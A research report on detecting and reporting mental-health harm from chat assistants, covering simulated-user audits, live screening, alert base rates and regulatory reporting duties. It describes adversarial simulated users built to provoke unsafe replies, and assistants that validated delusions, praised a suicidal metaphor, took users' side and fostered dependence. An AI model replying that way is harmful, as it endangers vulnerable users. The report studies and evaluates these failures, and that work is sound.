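The best evidence of harm concerns thinking and learning. In some experiments, people performed worse on later tasks after relying on an assistant, although results for critical thinking are mixed. There is very little direct evidence about suicide and psychosis, the harms that worry people most. Tests with simulated users show that assistants can give dangerous replies, but real users might ignore such replies or never see them.

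The figures on dependence are also hard to interpret. In one survey in the review, 76% of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence. But researchers often adapt dependence questionnaires from scales for smartphone or internet addiction, and nobody has checked the questionnaires against a clinician's assessment. Some also don't separate relying on an assistant for work from relying on it emotionally, so a high score may only mean that someone finds the product useful.

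After the companion app Soulmate shut down, researchers interviewed 58 of its users, who described the loss in terms similar to the death of a loved one. These interviews point to a harm that questionnaires given during normal use would miss, so deployers should also record what happens when they withdraw a product or substantially change its behaviour.

The review left out articles about benefits, as it was not designed to weigh harms against them. It also included preprints and did not assess the quality of individual studies. The number of articles about a harm shows how much attention researchers have given it, not how common it is.

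### Whether the rates for unguided programmes carry over

There is no deterioration rate for chat assistants, and neither the 5.8% rate for unguided iCBT nor its odds ratio of 0.62 against controls is a sound estimate for them.

The iCBT trials recruited people with depressive symptoms, but most people who use a general-purpose assistant are not looking for treatment. Many have low symptom scores, which have more room to rise than to fall, and others belong to the high-risk groups that many trials excluded. The deterioration rate among assistant users could therefore be higher or lower than 5.8%, and would change with the mix of users.

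Length of use also varies. Some people in the 185 accounts had used an assistant for two years or more, and a trial that ends after 16 weeks can't detect a dependence that takes a year to develop. Other people use an assistant only once, so an average across all users could hide a high rate of harm among the heaviest users.

The strongest reason not to apply the iCBT odds ratio to chat assistants is that their content differs from that of the courses. The apparent protection in the iCBT trials may come from the exercises the courses teach. An assistant may suggest the same exercises, agree that the user's situation is hopeless, or do both on different days. Its behaviour can also change for everyone at once when the deployer updates the model, so a safety result for GPT-4o may not apply to its successor, whereas a result for an iCBT course remains relevant as long as the course stays the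 same.

Finally, the iCBT estimate depends on control groups that had no programme, and such groups are becoming harder to assemble for chat assistants. Kuta and colleagues had to tell their controls not to use any chatbot for psychological help, but people on a three-month waiting list might well ignore this. If controls use one assistant while the treated group uses another, the trial compares two products and could find no difference even if both are harmful. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with existing users and blocking access. Their method works for two weeks of mostly practical use, but it would be hard to justify taking an assistant away from someone who relies on it in a crisis.

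The iCBT trials do suggest that some people will get worse whatever the product does. If depressed users of a chat assistant deteriorated at the same rate as the controls in those trials (9.1%), about 9,000 in every 100,000 would get worse within 6 to 16 weeks even if the assistant had no effect. Finding 9,000 cases among that many users would therefore not show that the product is harmful, and a deployer that finds only a handful is probably not measuring properly.

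To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 9.1% to 11%, a trial would need about 3,900 depressed people in each group. The Therabot trial had just over 100 people in each group, and not all of them were depressed.

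## Detecting users in trouble in live conversations

People tell a chat assistant how they are in their own words, and software can scan those words as they type, so a deployer can look for users in trouble without waiting for a trial or a questionnaire. Checks for this start before release, with simulated users.

### Simulated users

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called SIM-VAIL. One language model plays a vulnerable user, the assistant under test replies, and another model scores the replies.

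Each simulated user has one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or winning approval for a risky step. In one of the 30 combinations, a depressed person who has been cancelling plans and skipping therapy keeps asking whether it is all right to take a break from everyone. The model playing the user has instructions to steer the assistant towards a mistake without asking outright for ways to self-harm. The conversation ends after ten exchanges, or earlier if that model judges that the assistant has made a mistake.

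The scoring model rates the assistant from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions. One is overall concern, and most of the others cover specific faults, such as playing along with a delusion, encouraging dependence or downplaying symptoms. Each of the nine assistants talked to every simulated user three times, which gave 810 conversations.

Concern scores rose as conversations went on, and rose fastest when the simulated users had mania or psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe, some became unsafe almost at once, some got worse gradually, and some recovered. A test that grades a single reply would miss the gradual cases. But the simulated users were meant to cause mistakes, so the rise doesn't measure how quickly conversations with real people become unsafe.

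The researchers also replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The assistant's next reply was safer too, and a modest difference remained over the following exchanges. This is a good reason to check replies during a conversation, when a correction can still change its course.

To validate the scores, 27 doctors rated 375 of the exchanges. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the software's and 0.41 with one another's. The software was therefore about as reliable as a second doctor, but the doctors did not agree very well with one another. None of the ten who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist who co-wrote the paper rated a third of the full conversations and agreed with the software more closely than the doctors had. Two of the paper's authors work for Microsoft AI, which paid for the doctors'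 ratings. Microsoft's own assistant was not among the nine.

A deployer should repeat such a test for every new version and have a different model score the replies, because models in this study rated their own replies 0.9 points less concerning than other models did. The deployer should also test the finished product, because SIM-VAIL tested the nine models through developer interfaces, without the instructions, memory and filters that a consumer product may add.

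Other tests focus on suicide risk. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes VERA-MH, whose ten simulated users differ in their level of risk and in how openly they reveal it. Openness matters because an assistant may respond well to a plain statement but miss a hint.

### Simulated weeks between sessions

Some harms appear only after the conversation ends. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) simulated four weekly sessions and the weeks between them. Their list of bad outcomes, drawn partly from the Negative Effects Questionnaire, includes relapse, shame, damaged relationships and suicide.

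The 15 simulated patients all had an alcohol problem. After each reply, the model playing the patient updated ten ratings, such as hopelessness and confidence in coping. After each session, it wrote a diary of the following week, determined whether anything bad had happened, and assessed how much the therapist, the patient or outside circumstances were to blame.

The table covers 30 simulated courses of treatment for each product. Two of the assistants had instructions to use motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change.

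| Product | Adverse outcomes | Severe psychological crises | Suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no therapy instructions | 217 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini, motivational interviewing | 262 | 2 | 1 |
| Character.AI's "Psychologist" | 268 | 13 | 4 |
| ChatGPT, motivational interviewing | 362 | 12 | 1 |
| Printed self-help booklet | 489 | 4 | 4 |

These figures can't be used to estimate real rates. Thirteen of the 150 simulated patients died by suicide within four weeks, while only about 3% of high-risk outpatients receiving usual care in Simon's trial harmed themselves at all in 18 months. The booklet, an ordinary publication of a US health institute, did worst on adverse outcomes, which suggests that the simulation exaggerates decline in people who have nobody to talk to. Nine clinicians and students rated the patients' realism at 3.8 out of 5 on average, but simulated patients can seem realistic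 and still get worse far too often.

The simulation is more useful for finding faults. In one conversation, a simulated patient described being trapped in a "torture machine", and the Character.AI assistant praised the metaphor and helped to extend it. That reply needs correcting whether or not it would have harmed a real person. The ChatGPT results also show that therapy instructions can make some outcomes worse, so deployers should test such instructions before relying on them.

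### Screening with a therapist on call

*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a screening system used after release. Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists, offers patients an AI coach to use between sessions. Its system screened 352,649 conversations with the coach over about ten months.

Every message goes to two language models at once. One writes the coach's reply while the other checks for signs of danger, including suicidal thoughts, psychotic symptoms and violence at home. If the second model flags a mild concern, the coach asks how the person is and suggests sources of help. If it flags a serious concern, the software pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line and alerts the person's therapist, who decides whether to restore access.

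Another model later scores every conversation for quality. Clinicians read a selection made up mostly of conversations that scored low, involved a safety event or ran unusually long, along with some chosen at random. Scult and colleagues argue against having clinicians approve every reply, because people watching for rare events struggle to stay attentive for more than half an hour.

Clinicians confirmed poor quality about four times as often in conversations that the software had flagged as in the rest. Flagging helps them use their time well, but most of the poor conversations could still be unflagged. Suppose the software flags 10% of conversations, and that 8% of those and 2% of the others are poor. Flagged poor conversations would then make up 0.8% of all conversations, and unflagged poor ones 1.8%. Clinicians therefore also need to review a random sample of conversations.

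Reading conversations also led to two fixes. The safety model had been sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, so the company adjusted the model's thresholds. The coach had also been taking clients' side in quarrels, partly because its long memory of earlier messages led it to adopt their view of events. Shortening the memory reduced this.

Scult and colleagues do not report how many alerts were correct, how many people at risk the system missed or what happened to clients after an alert. They report that clients used more positive or hopeful language by the end of 61.9% of conversations, but a model made that judgement, and a client can end every chat politely while getting worse over a month. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, another advises it and the fifth collaborates with it on research. Their report is a useful guide to building such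 a system but weak evidence that the system prevents harm.

### When there is no therapist

Most chat assistants have nobody to alert, but they can still show users a crisis line. In Slingshot AI's assistant, Ash, the model that writes the replies can mention a crisis line, and separate screening software can display a banner with one.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) checked 20,000 Ash conversations for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Four of its six authors work for Slingshot AI. Another language model flagged possible cases, and psychologists read the flagged conversations that the screening software had missed. They confirmed 80 cases, and Ash had given crisis resources in 77 of them. The screening software had caught another 456 flagged conversations. Even if all 456 were real cases, the software caught only 85% of the total, so Ash's own responses mattered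 as a second safeguard.

The psychologists also read 600 conversations chosen at random. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash gave crisis resources in all six. Stamatis and colleagues calculate that failures could affect at most 0.5% of all conversations. This limit is less reassuring than it sounds, because only 1% of the sample involved any risk. Six successes in six cases are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 40% among conversations involving risk. The larger audit is more reassuring, though both audits measured whether Ash offered help, not whether anyone used it.

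ChatGPT users can choose a friend or relative as a partial substitute for the therapist. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), when software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. Trained staff then aim to review the case within an hour and decide whether to send the contact a short message asking them to check in on the user.

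Alerting a nominated contact protects only users who have set one up. Isolated users may have nobody to nominate, and a friend may not know what to do. A deployer without clinicians should be wary of pausing conversations, because it has nobody who knows the user and can decide when to resume. It is usually safer to show sources of help and keep talking.

### Why most alerts are false

Acute risk is rare, so even an accurate detector mostly flags people who are not in danger. Suppose 0.15% of a million users are at acute risk, in line with the weekly estimate in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). A detector that flags 90% of the people at risk (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99% of the others alone (its specificity) would flag 1,350 people who are at risk and 9,985 who are not.

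| | At acute risk | Not at acute risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| No alert | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 alerts, or 12%, are correct. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would increase that share to 13%, while raising the specificity to 99.9% would increase it to 57%, because nearly all the errors come from the much larger group of users who are not at risk.

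Developers' test results can therefore be misleading. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports that 87.5% of a filter's suicide alerts were right in a test where about one in seven examples involved suicide risk. If only 0.15% of users were at risk, a filter with the same sensitivity (96.7%) and specificity (97.8%) would be right in only about 6% of its alerts. Buyers should ask how common at-risk cases were in the test.

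A slower second check can remove many false alarms. If it kept 95% of the real cases in the table and rejected 95% of the false ones, 72% of the remaining alerts would be correct, but the number of people missed would rise from 150 to about 218. These figures assume the two checks make independent mistakes, which is optimistic when both rely on the same ambiguous words.

The second check also determines how many staff the deployer needs. If each alert takes five minutes to read and each reviewer reads for 30 hours a week, 11,335 weekly alerts require about 31 reviewers, and the 1,782 left after the second check require five. The Ash researchers ran their flagging model four times on each conversation, and at first sent psychologists anything flagged even once. This gave the psychologists too much to read, so the researchers later required three flags out of four. They had found no failures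 to offer help among the 318 conversations flagged only once or twice, so the stricter rule probably misses few of them. Other deployers might get a different result, so before raising a threshold they should check a sample of the conversations it would exclude.

### What false alarms and misses cost

If monitoring misses a user in crisis, the assistant may reply as usual, and the user could die. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT has sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked, usually because the software rated the content as less serious than it was.

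A false alarm does less damage than a missed case, but false alarms happen more often. They interrupt people who wanted to talk about something painful and may teach them to avoid certain words. An unnecessary message to a relative reveals something private and can cause a family crisis.

In the table, there are about seven false alarms for each real case. An automatic response to every alert is worthwhile only if its benefit to one person at risk outweighs the harm it does to seven others. Showing a crisis line easily passes this test if it helps at all. Contacting a relative might not, so a person should review the case first. Deployers should set a separate threshold for each response, with the lowest for responses that do little harm when the alert is false.

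Human reviewers will not settle every case either, and they are more dependable at recognising risk than at judging how well an assistant handled it. In 97% of conversations in the Ash audit, psychologists agreed on whether risk was present and whether the assistant had offered help. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether replies to distressed users were good, the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

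### Worsening over weeks

Someone can get much worse without writing an alarming message. A user might ask in March for ideas for a friend's birthday, in April for an excuse not to see friends, and in May for help sleeping through the day. Each request is ordinary, so to notice the decline, a deployer has to link the conversations and know how the person was at the start.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes about earlier signs of serious risk, which ChatGPT now keeps for a limited time and uses in later conversations. In OpenAI's tests of difficult suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations, the notes improved safe responses by 39%. They cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they would probably contain nothing about the user in the example.

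The best baseline is a regular symptom check-in with a fixed threshold for reliable deterioration. Changes in language, sleep or hours of use might help between check-ins, but a deployer should first test whether these signals predict rising symptom scores in users who have agreed to share both kinds of data. A dashboard built on untested signals could produce even more false alarms than the detector above.

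A long memory may help software notice a user's decline, but it can also lead the assistant to adopt the user's point of view, as with the coach that sided with its clients. One way to avoid this is to give the full history to the model that checks for danger and only a short history to the model that writes the replies.

### When a user declines help

Many people in crisis do not want to call a stranger. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 chat assistants in 2,550 scripted conversations. In each one, a simulated user mentioned suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you".

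The assistants recommended outside help in their first reply in 99.7% of conversations, but they differed in how long they kept recommending it when users refused. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94. Assistants that stopped sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support.

Persistence alone is a poor measure of safety, however. When the user changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about their safety in only 0.7% of its replies. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 173 (2.0%) asked what was stopping the person from getting it. Repeating a telephone number doesn't help someone who can't afford treatment or someone who fears being taken to hospital, and the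 two need different answers.

The newer version gave up sooner in all five pairs of versions the researchers compared. SIM-VAIL had found that newer versions mostly showed less concerning behaviour. The two studies tested different models and behaviour, so an update may improve one kind of safety and weaken another.

Nobody yet knows how often an assistant should repeat a referral, and a scripted user who refuses help in the same words each time only roughly approximates a frightened person. A sensible default is to ask why the user does not want help, address the reason if possible, keep checking on their safety and raise the subject again later. Deployers should also record when users refuse help, because all 17 of these products look almost perfect if the only measure is whether the assistant offered a crisis line.

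### People who stop using the product

Fewer alerts can mean that a product has become safer or that it has driven people away. Steenstra and colleagues tested an assistant instructed to shame its patients. All the patients quit after the first session, and the researchers recorded fewer self-harm crises than with the ordinary assistants, probably because the patients left before they could mention any. A deployer that tracked only crises in conversations might have judged this assistant the safest.

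Real users who leave early may also be at higher risk, as they were in Simon's trial. A therapist whose client stops using an AI coach may still see the client at the next appointment, but an assistant used without a therapist has no such follow-up. Its deployer should ask users at sign-up for permission to message them outside the app, and should do so if they stop responding after an alert. One or two messages are enough, since more may be unwelcome. If the user doesn't reply, the deployer should record the outcome as unknown.

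Some of these people will have moved to another assistant. Scult and colleagues acknowledge that clients could do this when their conversation is paused, though their impression is that clients value a supervised coach. Deployers could test this by asking people who return after a pause where else they went for help.

### Privacy

Screening exposes very private messages to software and sometimes to strangers. At Grow Therapy, only designated reviewers and the client's therapist can read conversations. The therapist's access is valuable in an emergency, but it may discourage a client from writing about a relapse or complaining about the therapist. Before they start, users should know who can read which messages, and when.

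The Ash audit used conversations without names, from people who had agreed to share them for research. Such records are good for measuring a system's errors, but nobody can use them to reach a person in danger. A deployer therefore needs identifiable alerts, which it deletes after a short time, and separate anonymous records for its statistics. Stamatis and colleagues point out that people who refuse to share their data may differ from those who agree. If those who refuse are more distressed, the audit will make the product look safer than it is.

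For most statistics in a wider surveillance programme, the deployer needs to keep only the date, the product version, the type of concern, the response and the reviewer's verdict, without the conversation's text. Serious cases are an exception, because investigators need the conversation to find out what the assistant did. Slingshot AI has not published its transcripts, for good reason, so outsiders cannot check the psychologists' decisions. A deployer could let an independent clinician read a random sample under a confidentiality agreement and publish how often the clinician disagreed with the original reviewers.

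## What laws and regulators require deployers to report

A deployer may have no duty to report harm among its users, even if it knows a great deal about that harm. Whether it must report depends mainly on what it says the product is for.

### Medical devices and other products

In the US, Britain and the EU, software that its manufacturer intends for diagnosing or treating an illness is generally a medical device, and the manufacturer must report serious incidents to a regulator. A general-purpose assistant usually isn't a device, even if people use it for diagnosis or treatment. If two apps ran on the same language model and gave a depressed user the same replies, device rules would cover only the one marketed as a treatment for depression.

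This leaves out most of what people use. By November 2025, when an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) met to discuss generative AI for mental health, the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but no generative AI device for a mental health condition, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Becker's Behavioral Health's *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use* notes that the FDA does not regulate most of the available AI mental health tools. The agency also chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk software that does count as a device.

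Diana Zuckerman, who heads the health research organisation NCHR, told the committee that the distinction between wellness tools and mental health devices is flawed, because vulnerable users can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Some lawmakers have started to restrict chatbots that are not regulated as devices. From July 2027, a new California law will require operators to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat children, unless the product is an FDA-regulated device built for that purpose.

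### Device reporting in the United States

A manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, according to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. It must also report a malfunction that would probably cause such harm if it happened again. The limit is five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals and outpatient clinics have ten working days to report deaths and serious injuries. Doctors' offices, where many people with depression get their care, do not have to report them.

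The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) defines a device as having "caused or contributed" to an injury if it may have been a factor, so a manufacturer can't hold back a report because nobody has proved the cause. But an injury is "serious" only if it threatens life, causes permanent impairment, or needs medical treatment to prevent permanent impairment. Unlike the usual definition of a serious adverse event in trials, this one doesn't mention hospital admission, so two weeks on a psychiatric ward might not count, although a life-threatening suicide attempt would.

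The 30 days start when an employee obtains information that reasonably suggests a reportable event. That makes sense for a faulty pump, which someone has to complain about. But if a user tells a therapy app that its advice led to a suicide attempt, the message might be processed only by software. On a literal reading, the 30 days would not have started, because no employee knows about the event. A manufacturer that reads more conversations therefore takes on more reporting duties than one that reads none.

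Manufacturers must also keep complaint files and check whether each complaint describes a reportable event. Patients can report to the FDA themselves. According to RAPS's *Section I*, reports go into MAUDE, a public database, with some details removed. Outsiders can search it for patterns, but they can't calculate a rate of harm without knowing how many people used the device.

### What the FDA's advisers recommended

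The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee considered a hypothetical prescription app, built on a large language model, for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. Its members wanted the manufacturer to watch for changes in the model's performance, overuse and use beyond the approved purpose. They also wanted clear ways for patients and clinicians to report adverse events. The agency's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that data collection should track trends and may include engagement, adherence and symptoms.

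Regular symptom data could reveal users who get worse slowly, which the duty to report deaths and injuries does not do. But this was advice about a hypothetical device, and it creates no duty for manufacturers. The chair also said at the start that the meeting would not focus on widely available AI tools.

Speakers disagreed about who should do the monitoring. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team built Therabot, said that models change so fast that developers must test them continuously, while the FDA audits how they do it. Miguel Amador of Complear Health wanted independent bodies to take part. Two speakers from MIT asked the FDA to make developers open their models to outside researchers, who could simulate crises. Jacobson's proposal is the most practical for an agency that Zuckerman described as understaffed, but auditing only the procedures could miss harm that the developer never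 measured.

### Britain and the European Union

In its 2025 guidance on digital mental health technology, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) considers both what the maker intends the product for and what the software does. Products for general wellbeing mostly fall outside the medical device rules.

Device manufacturers must monitor their products after release and report serious incidents. Anyone else, including patients, carers and health professionals, can report suspected harm from medicines and devices directly to the MHRA through the Yellow Card scheme. The scheme has a reporting page for software, apps and AI, but few people seem to know that it covers them. In the study by Taher and colleagues, 83% of the experts, who all worked in or knew about digital mental health in the UK, did not know that the scheme covered digital therapies.

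Yellow Card also depends on people being willing and able to report. Someone who is becoming more depressed may be neither, and may not suspect the app. Of the experts, 94% thought digital therapies could automatically collect patients' own ratings to help find risks. They also wanted to replace the scheme's broad "psychiatric disorders" category with one that has four subtypes: intentional self-harm, threats to others, suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and new mental health symptoms. None of the four clearly covers the worsening of a condition someone already had, which is the most basic harm.

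In the EU, Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation gives manufacturers 15 days to report a serious incident. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. British regulations in force since June 2025 set similar limits. The EU definition of a serious incident is broader than the American one because it includes serious but temporary deterioration in health.

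Article 88 also requires manufacturers to report a trend when less serious incidents or expected side effects become significantly more frequent or severe and this could change the balance of benefit and risk. This comes closest to a duty to report gradual harm, but it works only if the manufacturer knows the normal rate and keeps measuring it.

### State laws on companion chatbots

In the US, states impose most of the specific duties on chat assistants. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026. These laws mostly require deployers, which they call operators, to respond to suicidal users, and require much less reporting.

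California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), has been in force since January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A general-purpose assistant that remembers its users could well fall within the definition, even if its maker doesn't call it a companion.

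Operators must have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish details of it. They must also refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From 1 July 2027, they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. Each report covers the operator's protocols and how many crisis referrals the operator issued in the previous calendar year, so the first reports should cover 2026.

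The number of referrals is a poor measure of harm. The report gives the number of notices sent, but not how many people received them or how many users there are. The number also depends on the detector. In the previous section's example, if each alert led to one referral, raising the detector's specificity from 99% to 99.9% would cut the weekly count from 11,335 to about 2,350, although the risk to users would be unchanged. Operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but the Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* points out that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable.

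In September 2026, California enacted Adam's Law (SB 1119), named after a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Its main duties start on 1 July 2027. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that operators will have to alert parents to a threat of self-harm. But under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators don't always have to alert a parent. When they find a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, they must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

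If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must tell a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. It must also give outsiders, such as teachers or relatives, a way to report incidents, but those reports go to the operator, not the state. Independent auditors will check compliance. The attorney general can ask for an audit report if there is cause, but the report then stays confidential, according to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026).

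Since November 2025, New York law has prohibited offering an AI companion without a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). The law does not explain what counts as an "expression" of self-harm (Mondaq, *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws*). None of the five sections listed in the New York State Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025) is about reporting to the state.

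Oregon and Washington have passed laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. Operators there will have to report every year on their protocols for suicidal users and publish the reports at least on their own websites (Morgan Lewis, *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions*, 2026).

### The EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. An ordinary chat assistant is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the AI is itself a medical device, health incidents fall under the device rules instead. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment in force since that month had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

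Article 55 of the EU AI Act is more relevant to large chat assistants. It applies to companies that make general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Since August 2025, these companies have had to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. The duty falls on the model's maker, so a small company that builds a companion app on someone else's model is not covered.

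### Who must report what

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | To whom | How fast | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device rules | Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent | Yes, with details removed |
| EU device rules | Manufacturer | Serious incidents and significant trends | National authority | 2, 10 or 15 days for incidents | Mainly safety notices |
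| British device rules | Manufacturer | Serious incidents | MHRA | Similar to the EU | Mainly safety notices |
| Yellow Card | Anyone, voluntarily | Suspected harm | MHRA | No deadline | Not usually as individual reports |
| California, SB 243 | Operator | Protocols and number of crisis referrals | Office of Suicide Prevention | Yearly from July 2027 | Yes |
| California, Adam's Law | Operator that admits children | Imminent threat, known death or serious self-harm | A parent; for a threat, a crisis-line connection can replace this | As soon as practicable, from July 2027 | No |
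| New York | Nobody | Nothing | – | – | – |
| Oregon and Washington | Operator | Protocols for suicidal users | The public, through its website | Yearly; laws in force from January 2027 | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Serious incidents | National authority | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death; from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not routinely |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Maker of the model | Serious incidents | AI Office | Without undue delay | Not routinely |

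### A user who gets worse without a crisis

Daniel, an invented user aged 34, talks to a general-purpose assistant most evenings. The assistant never gives him a questionnaire. If it gave him the PHQ-9, he would score 9 at the start of March and 17 at the end of April, a rise well over the threshold for reliable deterioration. He has stopped seeing friends and begun to miss work, but he never mentions suicide.

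The device rules don't apply, because nobody markets the assistant as a treatment. Daniel has expressed no suicidal thoughts, so he adds nothing to California's count of referrals and does not trigger New York's protocol. The model's maker would report his case under Article 55 only if it learned that he had come to serious harm and connected the harm with its model, but it has no score, complaint or alarming message to alert it.

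If Daniel were 16 and lived in California, Adam's Law would help a little. The operator would have to assess the risk of severe psychological harm to children before releasing a new version, and a teacher who noticed his decline could report it to the operator. But the operator would not have to notify his parents, because he is in no imminent danger.

Now suppose the product is an approved device for depression and collects the PHQ-9 every week, so the manufacturer can see Daniel's decline. In the US, his decline still does not meet the regulation's definition of a serious injury. If he complained, the manufacturer would have to keep the complaint on file but would probably not have to send a report. In the EU, his decline might count as a temporary serious deterioration in health, although the manufacturer could argue that depression often gets worse on its own. If many more users than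 expected declined as he did, the manufacturer might have to report the trend. In Britain, Daniel or his doctor could also submit a Yellow Card report if either suspected that the app had contributed to his decline.

Daniel's case is most likely to reach a regulator if he uses a European medical device that measures symptoms, and even then it may be reported only as part of a statistic. None of the rules in the table clearly requires the deployer of a general-purpose assistant to record what happened to him.

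### Proposals to extend drug-style reporting

Au Yeung and colleagues want to adapt systems like Yellow Card to mental health harm from chat assistants. Clinicians would ask patients with new psychosis, mania or marked changes in behaviour about their chatbot use, as they already ask about drugs, and record the answers in a standard form. Developers would let users and families report harmful replies. Researchers and developers would use the reports to find and fix faults, and regulators would check that the fixes were made. The proposal would also create a legal duty to report incidents and give third parties a right to audit.

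Others at the FDA meeting went further. Sneha Dave of the group Generation Patient asked the agency to regulate AI companions as medical devices, and the consultancy Healthsperien called for a national registry to track the safety and effectiveness of generative AI mental health tools.

Au Yeung and colleagues themselves give several reasons for caution. Nobody counts the heavy users who come to no harm, and there is no agreed definition of a case. A label such as "AI psychosis" could stigmatise patients and draw attention away from other harms, and keeping conversation logs for investigators would risk users' privacy. These problems don't rule out a reporting scheme, since drug regulators collect reports of suspected harm without proof of cause in each case and treat them as a reason to investigate.

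Industry objects to the burden. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI told the FDA committee that existing rules deal with the main risks of low-risk wellness products, and asked it not to support overly prescriptive new ones. His company sells such a product, and showing that the risk is low would take the kind of monitoring that current rules don't require. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that companies could use FDA authorisation as a shield against people they had harmed.

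The most serious difficulty with requiring individual reports is that many users would get worse anyway. If users worsened at the same rate as the iCBT control groups, the deployer of a harmless product with a million depressed users would have to file about 91,000 reports within a few months, more than any regulator could investigate. Individual reports make sense for deaths, suicide attempts and dangerous replies, where a single conversation may reveal a fault. For slow worsening, a law should require deployers to report rates, with the number of users measured, the product version and a comparison group.

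California could not collect such rates under SB 243 as it stands, because the yearly report may contain only the items the law lists. An operator that wanted to add its number of users would have to publish it separately.

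## A surveillance programme for a chat assistant

A deployer could follow every rule described above and still know nothing about users like Daniel. The nine steps below would help it find out how many of its users get worse and whether its product contributes. Nobody has tested the programme as a whole, but most steps adapt existing research or company practices.

| Step | Existing practice | Still an untested proposal |
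|---|---|---|
| 1. State the question | Researchers have applied a framework to public data | Using it with a deployer's own data |
| 2. Check symptoms | Routine in trials and in England's talking therapies services | Sampling users of a chat assistant |
| 3. Ask about negative effects | Questionnaires for therapy and online programmes | Using them for chat assistants |
| 4. Open a reporting channel | A support group has collected reports | Linking each report to a model version |
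| 5. Compare versions | Companies compare user ratings; researchers have run small trials | Comparing symptoms before each release |
| 6. Set thresholds in advance | Routine in clinical trials | Binding thresholds for a live assistant |
| 7. Review serious cases | Some deployers consult clinicians | Reviewers whom the deployer does not control |
| 8. Change or withdraw the feature | OpenAI withdrew an update in 2025 | Withdrawal because of symptom data |
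| 9. Publish rates | OpenAI has estimated how many users show distress | Deterioration rates for each version |

The example throughout is Tern, an invented companion app with a million adult users. Its deployer wants to replace version A with version B, which remembers more about each user and has a warmer tone.

### 1. State the question

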